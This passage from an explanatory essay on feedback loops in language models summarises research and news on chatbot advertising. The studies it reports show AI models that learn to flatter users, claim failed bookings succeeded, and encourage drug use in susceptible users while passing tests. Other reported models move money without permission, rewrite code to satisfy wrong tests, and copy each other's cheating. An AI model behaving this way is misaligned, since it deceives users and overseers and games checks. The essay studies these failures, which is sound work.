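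The number of training rounds matters because the effect compounds. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, and users give a thumbs-up to 90% of flattering answers and 60% of the others. If engineers train each new version to imitate only the approved answers, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in every round.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
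| Share of answers that flatter | 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% | 82% | 97% |

A single pass adds half a percentage point, which a test could easily miss. The users' tastes and the engineers' objective never change, but flattery still spreads because each version produces more approved flattery, which the next is trained to imitate.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the users rated conversations with the latest version, and the researchers trained it towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones. The resulting version then held the next round of conversations.

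Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one setting, the model tried to book a user's ticket but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

Williams and colleagues therefore observed a full loop through training, but only in simulation. They trained each model until its ratings stopped rising. The simulated users had fixed habits, so they could not learn to distrust the chatbot or stop using it, as real users might.

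In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried making only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. A model that encouraged everyone would have lost approval from the other 98%, so the model learned the best strategy, which was to recognise the susceptible users from clues in the conversation and treat the rest properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from the original model's. This fault is harder for engineers to find than a 122-point headline, which they can see by opening the page, because they could read many of the chatbot's conversations without coming across it.

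The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then began to talk users out of travelling.

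The researchers note that companies already collect thumbs ratings from real users, and OpenAI trained its withdrawn GPT-4o update partly on such ratings.

### Loops that pass through the context

A model can also drift without any training. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) named this in-context reward hacking in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, and described two mechanisms:

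- In output refinement, the model revises its earlier text to get a better response. In their engagement experiment, a model wrote posts for Twitter and kept improving on its previous ones. The posts became more engaging to a simulated audience, and also more toxic.
- In policy refinement, the model changes its plan when it meets an obstacle. For example, a model that has to pay a bill from an account with too little money might take the money from another account without permission.

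Neither larger models nor more careful instructions fixed the problem. The engagement experiment had a full feedback loop, since each post influenced the next, but its models date from 2023.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a similar risk in theory. It analyses a method that keeps a model's high-scoring answers in the context to guide later ones. This helps if the score reflects what people want, but if the score has a flaw, the answers that exploit it stay in the context and lead the model to produce more like them.

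Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, tested newer models on 184 programming problems. They swapped the expected results of two of each problem's tests, which made both tests wrong. A model wrote a program, saw one test that the program had failed, and revised the program, for up to eight rounds. The researchers measured real success with a separate set of correct tests that the model never saw.

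All six models did worse after revising than on their first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it had kept improving on the same kind of problems when the tests were correct. GPT-5's results went up and down because it often changed its program to satisfy a wrong test, then changed it back when a correct test failed. The most common fault in most models was reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong test seemed right.

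This is a full feedback loop, since each program affected the feedback that shaped the next. It is weaker evidence of self-reinforcement, because the wrong tests were there from the start and the models' mistakes did not add more of them. It also concerns correct code rather than an audience's approval.

Training could worsen this fault or reduce it. After the researchers trained one small model on ordinary programming tasks, the number of such errors rose from 229 to 855. When they included deliberately wrong tests in the training, the number fell to 85.

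Models can also influence one another's contexts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) followed language models that post on a social network. Their posts became easier for a detector to identify as machine-written over time, which suggests that the models were reinforcing each other's style. A change in the models behind the accounts could produce the same trend, so the evidence for a loop is indirect.

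### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best evidence of a self-reinforcing loop in recent models concerns cheating, not engagement. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each problem included a faulty test that an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Among agents that ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and worked alone, 7% cheated.

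Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of the code each member submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Their cheats then entered the record for others to see, which completed the loop.

A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

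| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had most of the effect, and further cheats added less, much as further increases in type size would under diminishing returns. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

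Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

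Much of the early cheating probably had a source other than the planted cheat, which only its six neighbours could see at first. They made up about 3% of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest agents fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

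These results fit the definition of a self-reinforcing loop, because cheating led to more cheating over several rounds. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the spread would have stopped on its own, so the results do not show a runaway loop. The loop also depended on what the agents could see. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation. After the record for one problem had shown an accepted cheat, 70% of agents broke the rules on the next, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

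Labelling cheats correctly did not break the loop. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw the reviewed cheats went on to cheat. In the font model, a correct estimate of a headline's appeal reduces the loop gain to zero, but here other agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With them, the rate of cheating in the networks was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. The warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been recorded as accepted.

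### Advertising inside chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that they appear separately with a label. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one language model reads the conversation and picks candidate ads while another system writes the reply. Outside tracking reported by Search Engine Land is consistent with this, since ChatGPT's answers also cited only 3.63% of the advertisers. If the separation holds, a sponsor can't gain from the persuasive wording that Salvi and colleagues tested.

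The older kind of loop could still form. OpenAI chooses ads partly by a user's past interactions with ads and uses ad performance to improve relevance, so an ad that gets early clicks could appear more often and get more clicks. The prominence of ads is changing too. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a more visual format in October. If past clicks helped decide which ads received this format, it would have the same effect as larger type.

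In *Advertising in AI systems*, Wu and Bao (2025) consider what could happen if a company put sponsored content into a model's answers. The company might train later models on users' reactions to those answers, and these models could then keep favouring a sponsor without any sign that the preference began as an ad. Removing the sponsored text from the training data could leave users' replies referring to things that no longer appeared. Wu and Bao present this as a risk and do not report a case.

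Advertisers can measure only part of what their ads do. OpenAI gives them totals such as views and clicks. In June, after complaints, it added cost-per-click bidding and new measurement tools, according to *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (AdNews, 2026). But OpenAI's software writes the queries that match ads to conversations, and *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that advertisers can't see these queries. If an ad's click-through rate rises, the advertiser therefore can't easily tell whether the ad improved or the system moved it to more promising conversations.

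Basic benchmarks are also scarce. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.* (Southern, 2026) reports an estimate based on a panel of users tracked by the analytics company Similarweb, which put CTR above 1% in four countries but not in the United States. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that prices ranged from $3 to $22 per click in September. In November, *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (Osmundson, 2026) advised advertisers to judge results by sales and serious enquiries, because cheap clicks can mislead. Even sales can overstate an ad's effect, since someone who asks a chatbot about tents may be about to buy one anyway. Comparing users who saw the ad with a randomly chosen group who did not would avoid this error.

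The effects on users are harder to see. In March, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported no impact on its measures of consumer trust and said few people dismissed the ads. It gave no figures, and six weeks was too short to reveal the loss of time that appeared in the 19-week Facebook experiment.

If a company let sponsors influence its chatbot's answers, ordinary measures of satisfaction might not reveal it. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues offered readers a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. Readers the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others, and only 22% of them had noticed any bias. When the researchers explained what the chatbot had done, the share who kept their books fell by about 5 percentage points.
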